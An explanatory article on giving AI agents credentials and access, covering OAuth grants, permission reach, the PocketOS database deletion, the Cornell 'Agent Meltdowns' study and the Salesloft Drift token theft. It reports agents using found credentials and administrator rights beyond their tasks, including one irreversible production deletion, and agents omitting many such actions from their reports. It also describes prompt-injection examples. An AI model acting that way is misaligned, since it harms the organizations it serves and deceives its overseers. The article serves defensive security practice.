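# Credentials, Accounts and Workspaces for AI Agents

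## What an agent needs before it can work

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. An agent in an accounts department might read a supplier's invoice, find the matching order and enter a payment for a person to approve. Somebody must first give it access to the finance system, which accepts requests only from callers that present a credential. A credential is anything that proves to a system that a caller may act, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in session. The agent also needs a machine to run on and a network connection to the systems it works on.

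Organizations have managed access for employees and ordinary software for decades, under the name of identity and access management, and much of that practice carries over to agents. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early agent deployments as a return to habits the field had been trying to break for years, among them shared passwords, keys that never expire and permissions far wider than the job requires. The newer difficulty is that an agent chooses its own steps from instructions in ordinary language, and it can choose badly or follow instructions from the wrong person.

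### What the organization supplies

An agent that does continuing work first needs an identity, usually an entry in the organization's identity provider, the central system that signs in users and software and controls what they may use. The entry has to outlast any single run of the agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that agents can lack memory between sessions and that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Permissions and log records therefore need something more stable to attach to. The entry also needs a sponsor, the named person answerable for it. Without a sponsor, an agent's permissions can stay in force long after the project that needed them has ended.

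The identity then needs credentials. For most business software, this means an API token, a string that accompanies a request to a program's interface and identifies the caller and its permissions. Short-lived tokens are safer, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that a long task can outlast the token it started with. The agent therefore needs a way to get new tokens without a person present, and whatever it uses to renew them is itself a longer-lived credential.

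Credentials only help on systems that the organization has connected to the agent. Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, and an MCP server is a program that offers a system's functions to agents. A connection stays open after someone approves it once, but the tool at the other end may change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the same name and inputs but begins to forward data to an outside service, which the original approval didn't cover.

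An agent that deals with suppliers or colleagues needs a channel for messages, often a mailbox. The address has to stay the same because suppliers reply to the one they have on file. A stable address also lets anyone who knows it send text to the agent. Many services send password-reset links by email, so someone who controls the mailbox may also be able to take over the accounts registered to it.

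The workspace is the machine, container or virtual desktop in which the agent runs, with its files and network connections. Network traffic leaving the workspace is called egress. Continuity of the workspace means keeping the same installed software, the same open network routes and often a browser that is still logged in. Some organizations provide no separate workspace and run the agent on an employee's own computer, under her account. NIST accepts that local agents will remain in use and suggests running them in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit what they can access.

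Finally, an agent needs storage so that unfinished work and notes survive from one session to the next. According to the same post, people and programs often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs. Any credentials left in the agent's storage also persist between sessions.

All of these provisions keep working when nobody is watching, which makes them useful to the organization but also to a thief. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, while a permanent key found there still gives the same access as when it was logged. Conditions can also change during a long job. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's details change or the approver withdraws approval. The agent's credential is still valid when the message goes out.

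### Three ways to give access

An agent can get its permissions through a person's account, an account shared with other software, or its own account. The choice matters when someone reads the log to find out what happened or needs to revoke the agent's access.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's account. She types her password into the agent's settings, or runs the agent on her laptop, where it works inside her sessions. Services then log the agent's actions under her name, often in a form South calls indistinguishable from her own. An investigator who finds 300 deleted records cannot tell whether she or the agent deleted them, and the employee cannot prove that she didn't. To cut the agent off, an administrator has to change her password or end her sessions, which also locks out the employee and every other program that has the password. *The OAuth 2.0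 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists this problem among the reasons for designing an alternative. Another is that a program with the owner's password can do everything the owner can, for as long as the password remains valid.

A service account is an account used by software rather than a person. Many companies already have one with wide permissions, perhaps for a nightly export, and adding an agent to it takes minutes. The log then shows only the account's name, not which program used it. Revoking the account's access to stop the agent also stops the nightly export and anything else colleagues have attached. An administrator who doesn't know everything that uses the account may hesitate to revoke it when quick action is needed. The arrangement seems to be common. Otsuka and colleagues, citing an earlier source, report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys and that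 only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

An agent identity is an account or directory entry that belongs to one agent. It lets the organization limit what the agent can do, log its actions under its own name, and revoke its access without cutting off employees or other automated jobs, such as a nightly export. Several vendors now sell directory entries designed for this purpose, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

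A separate identity is the better foundation for continuing work, but somebody has to create each one, answer for it and retire it, in directories that are already crowded. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in which these outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. Revoking an identity's current credentials is not enough to retire it, since it may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. South therefore recommends deleting the identity itself from every system that has a record of it. A separate identity also doesn't narrow an agent's permissions. An administrator can copy all of the shared account's permissions to the new identity, which leaves the agent's actions clearly logged but its permissions far too broad. Under the rule of least privilege, an actor gets only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as the task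 requires them.

### An OAuth grant from consent to revocation

OAuth is the standard by which a user or organization grants software a limited token without sharing a password. Hardt's specification names four parties. Suppose that an accounts clerk wants an agent to read the folder in which invoices arrive. The clerk is the resource owner and the agent's software is the client. The document store that holds the folder is the resource server. The authorization server signs the clerk in and issues the tokens, and in a company it is often part of the identity provider. In the usual form of the grant, four steps lead from consent to the first file:

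1. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server with a request for particular scopes. A scope is the named set of actions or resources that a token permits, here reading files in the invoice folder.
2. The clerk signs in and sees the request. If she consents, the authorization server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a code. Only the authorization server has seen her password.
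3. The software proves its own identity to the authorization server, presents the code and receives an access token. This exchange does not pass through the browser, where the token might leak.
4. The software attaches the access token to each request it sends to the document store. The store checks that the token is valid and returns the file.

How much protection this gives depends on the scope in step 1 and the check in step 4. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) advises restricting each token to the minimum the application needs, and preferably to a single resource server, which should refuse any request outside the token's permitted actions. It also prohibits an older variant of the grant in which the software collected the user's password and exchanged it for a token.

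When the clerk's access token expires, the document store returns an error. The agent's software can then use a refresh token, if the authorization server issued one with the original access token. The software sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The clerk does not have to be present, so the agent can keep working months after she gave her consent.

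A thief therefore gains most from the refresh token, since it represents everything the clerk granted. One defence is rotation, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the previous one. If a thief and the agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The server cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it also revokes the live token, and the agent has to go back to the clerk for a new grant. Lodderstedt and Bradley's group also recommend that a refresh token expire after a period without use. That works well for an abandoned agent but hardly helps with one that renews its access every hour, because its token is never idle. An agent that runs only once a quarter may lose its access between runs.

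Revoking a token does not always end access immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires authorization servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens. Some access tokens contain all the information the resource server needs, so it accepts them without checking with the authorization server that they are still valid. The email service Resend states on its *Revoke Token* page that revoking the refresh token stops every token issued under the grant. The printing service ezeep states on its *Token Revocation* page that access tokens cannot be revoked, though they expire within an hour. An agent can do a lot in that time. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds.

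The clerk's grant is an example of delegated access, in which an agent acts for a named person, within that person's permissions. Hardt also defined a grant that involves no person, called client credentials. The software presents its own credential and receives a token for resources arranged in advance, which suits an agent that has its own identity and runs a nightly job. A delegated token normally lists the clerk as its subject, so a service that logs only the subject will show her name, much as if the agent had used her password. To fix this, South proposes a token that identifies both the person who delegated and the agent that acted.

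### Why an agent's permissions are hard to list

A developer who writes a program to copy invoices into a ledger can read the code and list every call it makes, and therefore every permission it needs. That list stays correct until somebody changes the code. An agent starts from a goal and chooses its calls as it works, partly based on what it has just read. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, reports a summary of the replies and still invites comments.

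Zhou and Zhang argue that a task may have no single list of required permissions to predict. In their example, an agent writing a report from company records can either process the approved records locally or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans would produce an adequate report, a reviewer who sees only the second will still approve all its permissions, because that plan needs each of them. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. If *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* needs and *G* is the set already granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan for which *A(π)* ⊆ *G*, and propose a wider grant only if it finds none.

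For a narrow and repetitive job, an organization can do much of this in advance by settling on one plan and granting only what that plan needs. The agent will then get stuck on unusual cases, such as an invoice in a format nobody foresaw, and a person will have to take over. The agent could instead ask for each extra permission as it comes up, but NIST and South both expect people who see many such requests to start approving them without reading. Nobody seems to have a settled method for open-ended jobs, so organizations can be expected to grant broad access "to be safe".

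### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent reads a lot of material that its user did not write. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A line of white text at the foot of an invoice would be enough. The attacker does not need a password or have to break into anything.

The result is a case of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with authority that is led to use it for someone without it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user has allowed a report agent to send a summary to Alice, whose address comes from a trusted directory. A document that the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory entry helps the agent carry out the user's choice, whereas following the instruction would disclose the summary to someone nobody has authorized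 to receive it. The language model receives both as text. If the agent follows the instruction, the mail service may send the message anyway, because the scope of the agent's token permits it to send mail but omits the user's restriction to Alice.

This kind of confusion can happen without an attacker. South points out that teams now put agents in shared chat channels, where members have different levels of access, and that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people at once. A junior colleague who asks such an agent for a salary figure they aren't allowed to see may get it.

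Better models may fall for fewer hidden instructions, but an organization planning its provisioning can't count on none getting through. Booth and colleagues ask both how to prevent injection and how to limit the harm once it has happened. The harm depends mostly on what the agent is able to do when an injection succeeds.

### Reach, and an invoice agent with 40 permissions

Reach is every action an agent could take with the credentials and network routes available to it, whether or not its task calls for it. To count it, take all the actions permitted by any credential the agent can read or use, count each action once, and subtract those on systems that its network cannot contact. With *C* for the agent's credentials, *P(c)* for the actions that credential *c* permits and *U* for the actions on systems out of contact:

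reach = (the union of *P(c)* over every *c* in *C*) − *U*

The definition includes credentials that the agent can merely read, because an agent trying to finish its task may use what it finds. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. Zhou and Zhang similarly want researchers to test agents by examining both what an agent did and what unauthorized effects remained possible.

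An invoice agent at an invented company needs 4 permissions: to read files in the invoice folder, read purchase orders, read supplier records, and create draft payments for a clerk to approve. The first permission is in the document store and the other three are in the finance system. To save time, the company gives the agent an existing shared account with 40 permissions: 18 in the finance system, 10 in the document store and 12 in the payroll system. If the agent can connect to all three systems over its network, its reach is 40 permissions.

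The company could then restrict egress with an allowlist of the systems the workspace may contact, and leave payroll off it. The 12 payroll permissions would remain, but the agent couldn't use them, so its reach would fall to 28. If the company instead gave the agent a dedicated identity with the 4 permissions it needs, its reach would fall to 4, with or without the allowlist.

Now suppose an administrator left a token in a workspace file after a repair. The token permits 60 actions in the finance system, including the 3 the agent already has. The agent's reach grows to 61 actions, those 60 plus the one it is permitted in the document store.

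| Arrangement | Reach | Beyond the 4 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | 40 | 36 |
| Shared account, payroll off the allowlist | 28 | 24 |
| Dedicated identity | 4 | 0 |
| Dedicated identity, administrator's token in a file | 61 | 57 |

One forgotten file gives the carefully provisioned agent a larger reach than the shared account had. The allowlist doesn't prevent this because the agent must contact the finance system to do its job. If the token had been for payroll, the allowlist would have kept the reach at 4. Revoking the agent's identity would not disable the token, and the finance system's log would record anything the agent did with it as the administrator's action.

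The count applies to the agent inside its workspace, and a thief may have more access. Someone who copies the shared account's password and uses it from another machine is not subject to the allowlist and has all 40 permissions, unless the payroll system itself rejects unknown addresses. OAuth partly addresses this problem with sender-constrained tokens, which the 2025 guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues recommends. The caller has to prove that it also holds a particular secret, so a copied token is useless without that secret.

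Reach also counts all actions equally, though some can do more harm than others. One of the shared account's 36 surplus permissions might be to change a supplier's bank details, which is worth more to a fraudster than the other 35 together. Even an agent with a reach of 4 can be exploited. Hidden text in an invoice could lead it to draft a payment that the company does not owe, and the clerk would then have to catch the error before approving the draft.

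## The PocketOS database deletion and the scope of API tokens

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on its code deleted the company's live database with one request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. There was no attack, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The request succeeded because the agent had found an API token that permitted far more than PocketOS realized.

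The main source for the agent's steps is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both posts reproduce the same deletion request, so the deletion is not in dispute. The accounts differ on how broad the token's permissions had to be, what happened to the backups and who should have prevented the deletion.

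### From the staging task to the recovery

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. According to Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a service's data. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool.

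The agent then sent Railway a volumeDelete request with the volume's identifier and the token. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database that paying customers were using, and its backups disappeared from PocketOS's account along with it. The newest copy the company could still use was three months old.

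When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. It is unclear from Crane's post whether the agent used the wrong identifier or the environments shared a volume.

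Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the database, although the payment system was still billing them. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

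Cooper's team recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Cooper told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, who gave the same figure. The "30 hours" in many headlines is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. The time from deletion to recovery was closer to two days. Reports from before the recovery, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe three months of records as gone. Tom's Hardware's later *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was back "apparently in full".

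Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway separately keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as a fire or a hardware failure. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy the team restored. PocketOS therefore lost access to its recent backups, but Railway apparently still had them. This did not help the rental companies until Sunday, because PocketOS could not restore the backups itself.

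### What each kind of access would have allowed

Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it carries full administrator rights, and that nobody can limit one by operation, environment or resource. That overstates the problem. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, and Railway's *Public API*, the company's documentation page on tokens, describes the same four:

| Access | What it covers | Could it have deleted the database? |
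|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may do, in every workspace | Yes. The agent found a token of this kind |
| Workspace token | Every project in one Railway workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Not if it was for staging; possibly if it was for production |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approved when granting it | Probably not, without an administrator scope |

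A workspace is Railway's term for a team's shared area for its projects, not the machine an agent runs on. A workspace token would have been little improvement for a small company that keeps everything in one workspace. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as administrator access and to share it only with people they would make administrators.

A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion if the volume belonged only to production. But PocketOS had created its token to manage domains, and its customers' domains presumably lead to production, so a project token for that job would have been a production token. Railway says that a project token works only in a specific environment, but doesn't mention any limit on what the token can do there. Crane was therefore right about operations, though wrong about environments and resources. It is less clear whether Railway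 would have accepted a project token for the deletion request, because it rejects them for some other requests. In the forum thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a user called lofimit reports that two kinds of configuration change need at least a workspace token.

OAuth is the only one of the four that separates deletion from other work. In a thread started by brezzy1337, a Railway employee explained that an OAuth token needs an administrator scope for the project or workspace before it can delete a service, while a personal API token skips that check. The same rule presumably applies to volumes. However, Railway offers OAuth mainly to outside applications that act for its users, so a company managing its own domains had little reason to consider it. Railway announced OAuth login for its command-line tool in *Changelog #0284* (2026), three weeks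 before the incident, but the token in PocketOS's file still worked.

The domain job needed perhaps two or three actions, but PocketOS left an account token where the agent could read it, which let the agent do anything the account's owner could do on Railway. Abdelwahab adds that the token was on the user's own machine, so the agent was apparently working among a developer's other files. A separate workspace containing only the staging code would have kept the token away from the agent, unless the file that held the token was part of that code.

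### Why PocketOS had the broadest token

Abdelwahab says a narrower scope existed but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Users create account and workspace tokens on the same page of their account settings, where they choose a workspace from a dropdown menu. Selecting "No workspace" creates an account token, which gives the broadest access even though the label suggests less. Project tokens are on a separate page in each project's settings. Crane says that nothing in the process warned him.

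Error messages also lead users to choose broad tokens. The first test query in Railway's documentation requests the user's name and email address, and it works only with an account token. A user who tries it with a narrower token gets the reply "Not Authorized", with no indication of which scope is missing. kkeril ran into this in spring 2026 (*API token doesn't work*), and another user advised selecting "No Workspace" from the dropdown. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, someone whose automated job kept failing got similar advice and marked the question as solved.

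Both answers fixed the immediate problem. A token that is too broad can work without errors, possibly for years, so nobody goes back to narrow it, whereas one that is too narrow causes an error within seconds. The PocketOS token was presumably used to manage domains without trouble until the agent used it to delete the database.

### The dispute over fault

Crane puts most of the blame on Railway. He objects that a single request could destroy production data without confirmation, that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data, and that a token made for managing domains could delete databases. He also points out that Railway was promoting a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. Railway responds that its API carried out an authenticated request, as it would for any automated deployment script. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI"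 with a fully permissioned token.

Railway's documentation stated in February that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and its API documentation described volume deletion as permanent. But Railway also knew that customers could still delete data by mistake. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, a customer trying to fix a storage conflict used the same request and deleted the wrong production volume. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked in *Postgres volume lost* for any copy that Railway might have. An employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The reply did not mention disaster backups. The customer seems to have made the mistake personally, which suggests that the danger did not depend on using an agent. The exchange also suggests that other customers should not count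 on a recovery as rapid as PocketOS's, which followed a very public complaint.

Crane argues that Cursor's maker advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production, and that Cursor has failed before. He cites an incident in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after a user had told it to stop, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. He also argues that the agent broke explicit safety rules. However, the rule it quoted prohibits destructive "git commands", which are commands to the version-control system where developers keep their code. Its wording did not cover a deletion request to a hosting provider, although a careful developer would have understood it to, and the agent said afterwards that it did. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS required a person to approve the agent's commands before they ran. Cursor's account of events is also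 missing. ABC News asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

Crane defers the question of how much the model was to blame to another post. But he argues that nobody could tell him a better model would have avoided the mistake, because PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship.

Others blamed PocketOS. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file". The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. According to Crane, nobody made that decision, because the access came with a token whose powers nobody had checked. That doesn't excuse PocketOS, which kept a permanent token on a machine where an agent was working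 and had its only recent backups with the provider that held the original data.

All of them contributed, but an organization setting up its own agents can learn more by asking which safeguards would have worked regardless of what the model did. The written rules depended on the model applying them at the right moment. A token without delete permission would have blocked the request, and if the deletion had been reversible, the disruption would have been much shorter than two days.

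### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway made deletions through its API reversible, as it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288*. It now erases the data 48 hours after a volumeDelete request, as it already did for deletions in the dashboard, so a wrong guess no longer destroys data immediately. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. A delay lets automated scripts keep working, since nobody has to approve each request, but the data can be recovered only if someone notices the deletion within two days. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, but a company that opens an archive once a quarter might not notice its loss in time.

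The 48-hour delay also applies only when the volume itself is deleted. On 7 May, a customer accidentally replaced a production volume and lost the data on it. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, explained that the delay does not cover a volume that the customer has wiped. An agent that empties a volume, or signs in to the database and deletes records, can still do permanent damage.

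Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups, which addresses the failure that left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. But according to *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide that Railway was publishing in the autumn of 2026, wiping a volume still deletes all of its backups, and only offsite copies that the customer makes survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide recommends scheduling these copies and practising a restoration before an emergency, and suggests sending the copies to a separate storage area on Railway or to another provider. Another provider looks safer for a company worried about agents, because a Railway account token may also reach the storage area on Railway. The company also has to keep the credential for the offsite copies where the agent cannot read it.

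Making the choice of token clearer would address the mistake PocketOS made when it created the token. Abdelwahab promised to look again at the process, and Railway's documentation now has a table of token types with the best use for each, and a warning that the account token is the broadest. Users still cannot limit an API token to particular operations. One user had asked for read-only tokens in a thread started by mariocodesforfun, hoping for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents. In August 2026, dimau asked for the same thing in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. The recommended alternative was to instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

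Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's remote MCP server to avoid keeping long-lived tokens in files. The user signs in through a browser and selects the workspaces and projects that the agent may use. The server issues short-lived tokens that do not have to be saved on disk, so a later search of the machine would not find them. Railway also lets users see which applications they have authorized through OAuth, remove individual projects from a grant, or revoke the grant and immediately invalidate all its tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab is wrong to claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Connecting through the remote server also does not revoke tokens already on the machine, so PocketOS would still have had to find and revoke the old one.

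Railway has since made the connection easier to set up. Its page for coding agents offers a single-command installation, after which the agent is "signed in as you". This is delegated access, so an organization that uses it should check which projects the person can administer before the agent starts work.

In the title of the post, Abdelwahab promises that guardrails will fix the problem. Railway sells a feature called Guardrails that lets administrators block certain actions by other members of a workspace. At the time of the incident, Guardrails had two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet. On 22 May, Railway (2026) added a third, which restricts the code sources that members can deploy from. None of the three would have prevented an account token from deleting a volume.

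### Whether other agents do the same

The PocketOS deletion required an unlucky combination of an error, a powerful token within reach and a request that nobody could undo. The last two depended on how people had set up the systems. Judging how unusual the agent's behaviour was requires knowing how often agents respond to an ordinary error by doing something nobody authorized. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), by four computer scientists at Cornell University, measures this directly and cites Crane's post among the incidents that motivated the work. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved.

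They gave agents simple office and research tasks inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and arranged for something to go wrong. There were seven scenarios:

- a local file that the agent was supposed to summarize did not exist;
- a script needed a piece of software that was missing;
- the agent lacked permission to read a file;
- the agent had to find a value in a protected file that required administrator rights;
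- a web address returned a "not found" error;
- a web page loaded without the details the user had asked for;
- a website refused requests because there had been too many.

In the main study, Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands): OpenAI Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and HAL Generalist Agent. They then ran smaller sets of tests with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, but did not run every model in every harness. A pilot added Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

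Out of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Medium severity meant a non-negligible risk, even if something blocked the attempt, and high severity meant substantial consequences for privacy, security or safety. The agents did not mention about half of these behaviours in their final reports to the user. Some omissions involved unsuccessful plans, but the agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they had successfully carried out. An organization therefore can't rely on an agent's summary to find out what it did, and needs logs from the systems it used.

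For comparison, the group applied the same grading to 406 successful runs in which no error occurred. Only one contained a behaviour of medium severity, and none contained anything worse. The tasks were the same, so the errors appear to explain most of the difference. The comparison leaves out error-free runs that failed, which may have received worse grades.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The missing web page accounts for 840 of the 1,920 runs in the main study, and the group found problems in 69.5% of them. The rate was 91.7% when a website refused further requests and 10.6% when a script lacked a piece of software. An agent can usually install missing software, so it may have had little reason to look elsewhere after that error.

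The two scenarios with restricted files most resemble what happened at PocketOS. The agent couldn't do its task with the access it had been given, and a large majority of these runs ended in a meltdown. Agents used administrator rights they had not been told to use, loosened permissions or revealed protected contents. In one run, an agent was asked for a single value from one file and was refused access. It searched the machine, discovered that it had administrator rights, and printed a collection of settings that included the researchers' own OpenAI key. Like the Cursor agent, it looked for a way around an obstacle and found a credential unrelated to its task.

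These meltdowns can also cause trouble outside the experiment. During a trial run, an agent that couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website downloaded every text file from his public code collections. One was a safety test containing requests for dangerous information. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

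The 64.9% may not match the rate an ordinary office would see. Language models graded the behaviours, using categories that the researchers had revised by hand. In a sample of 260 behaviours, human experts agreed with the grader on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity ratings. When the researchers had a second model check 150 meltdown runs, it found a meltdown in only 82% of them. The categories are also broad, and can include trying a different website after a refusal or advising the user to loosen a file's permissions.

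The setup was also permissive. Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to the files and commands in their containers, and the researchers argue that many people run them this way. In the scenario where an agent lacked permission to read a file, it could take administrator rights without entering a password. An agent that does so is arguably only using access somebody gave it, but so was the agent that used the Railway token. An organization that configures its machines more strictly should see fewer successful attempts, even if the agents try just as often.

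The evidence on Claude is limited. The pilot consisted of 80 runs over four scenarios, half of them with the agent told to persist until it reached its goal. A meltdown occurred in 53 runs, roughly the same proportion as in the main study, though the agent failed to disclose only 32% of the behaviours. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one PocketOS used, the group did not test Cursor, and none of the scenarios involved a cloud database. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often an agent will delete a cloud database. It does show that searching for a way round an error is common across products from several companies, and that setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce it.

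Meltdown runs had more steps on average than other runs, so a step limit could prevent some meltdowns, but it would also interrupt successful runs. The Cornell group tested this on its own data and found that a limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 10.6% of the successful error-free runs. A limit of five would have prevented half of the meltdowns but cut short more than a third of the successful error-free runs.

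## The Salesloft Drift theft and credentials held by a vendor

The token in the PocketOS case was on a developer's machine, where the company could have found and revoked it. A company that buys an agent as an online service usually leaves the credentials with the vendor, which holds similar ones for its other customers. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from one such vendor, Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' systems on Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests.

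The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft's customers put on their websites. Drift connected to Salesforce, email and other business systems through OAuth, and Salesloft kept the tokens in Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The loss came from where Salesloft kept the tokens. Nobody tricked the agent with hidden instructions, and the attackers could use the tokens without exchanging messages with it, so a more careful model would have made no difference.

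### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where it posts security notices, the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intruder had used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and had copied code and the secrets that programs read from their settings. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub, and Mandiant didn't explain it in its final summary either.

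The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted the records of each type, then exported large volumes of them, including customer accounts, possible sales, user details and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Long-term AWS keys are easy to search for because their identifiers contain the letters AKIA. Google's team believes that collecting credentials was the main purpose. The attackers also deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs.

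Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was one of the affected customers. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) reports that the attackers explored Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 9 August and took data between 12 and 17 August. Exporting the text of its support cases took just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in support requests, but some paste them in while trying to fix a problem. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious use of them. Drift was only permitted to read some support cases, so a review of its permissions would not have revealed those tokens.

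The number of organizations that lost data is less clear. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number" of customers. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News. One affected company was the security firm Palo Alto Networks, whose *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes its loss as mostly business contacts, internal sales information and basic case data.

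### Why passwords and second factors did not help

An administrator at each customer had signed in to Salesforce and approved Drift's connection, supplying a second factor, such as a code from a phone, if the company required one. Drift could then use its refresh token to keep connecting without asking the administrator again. The attackers had tokens that Salesforce had issued after those checks, so they did not need a customer's password or code.

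Changing the password afterwards would not have shut the attackers out. SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* explains that the application holds the tokens, so a password reset doesn't revoke them. An administrator has to remove the application's grant. The theft is also hard to notice. Microsoft (2026), which compares Drift with two later cases, found that the attackers' activity often looked like the integration's normal work and did not produce the usual signs of a suspicious login.

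### What each control would have done

Salesloft's customers could not inspect how it stored their tokens, but they had some control over what a stolen token could do. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, apologized to its own customers and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*.

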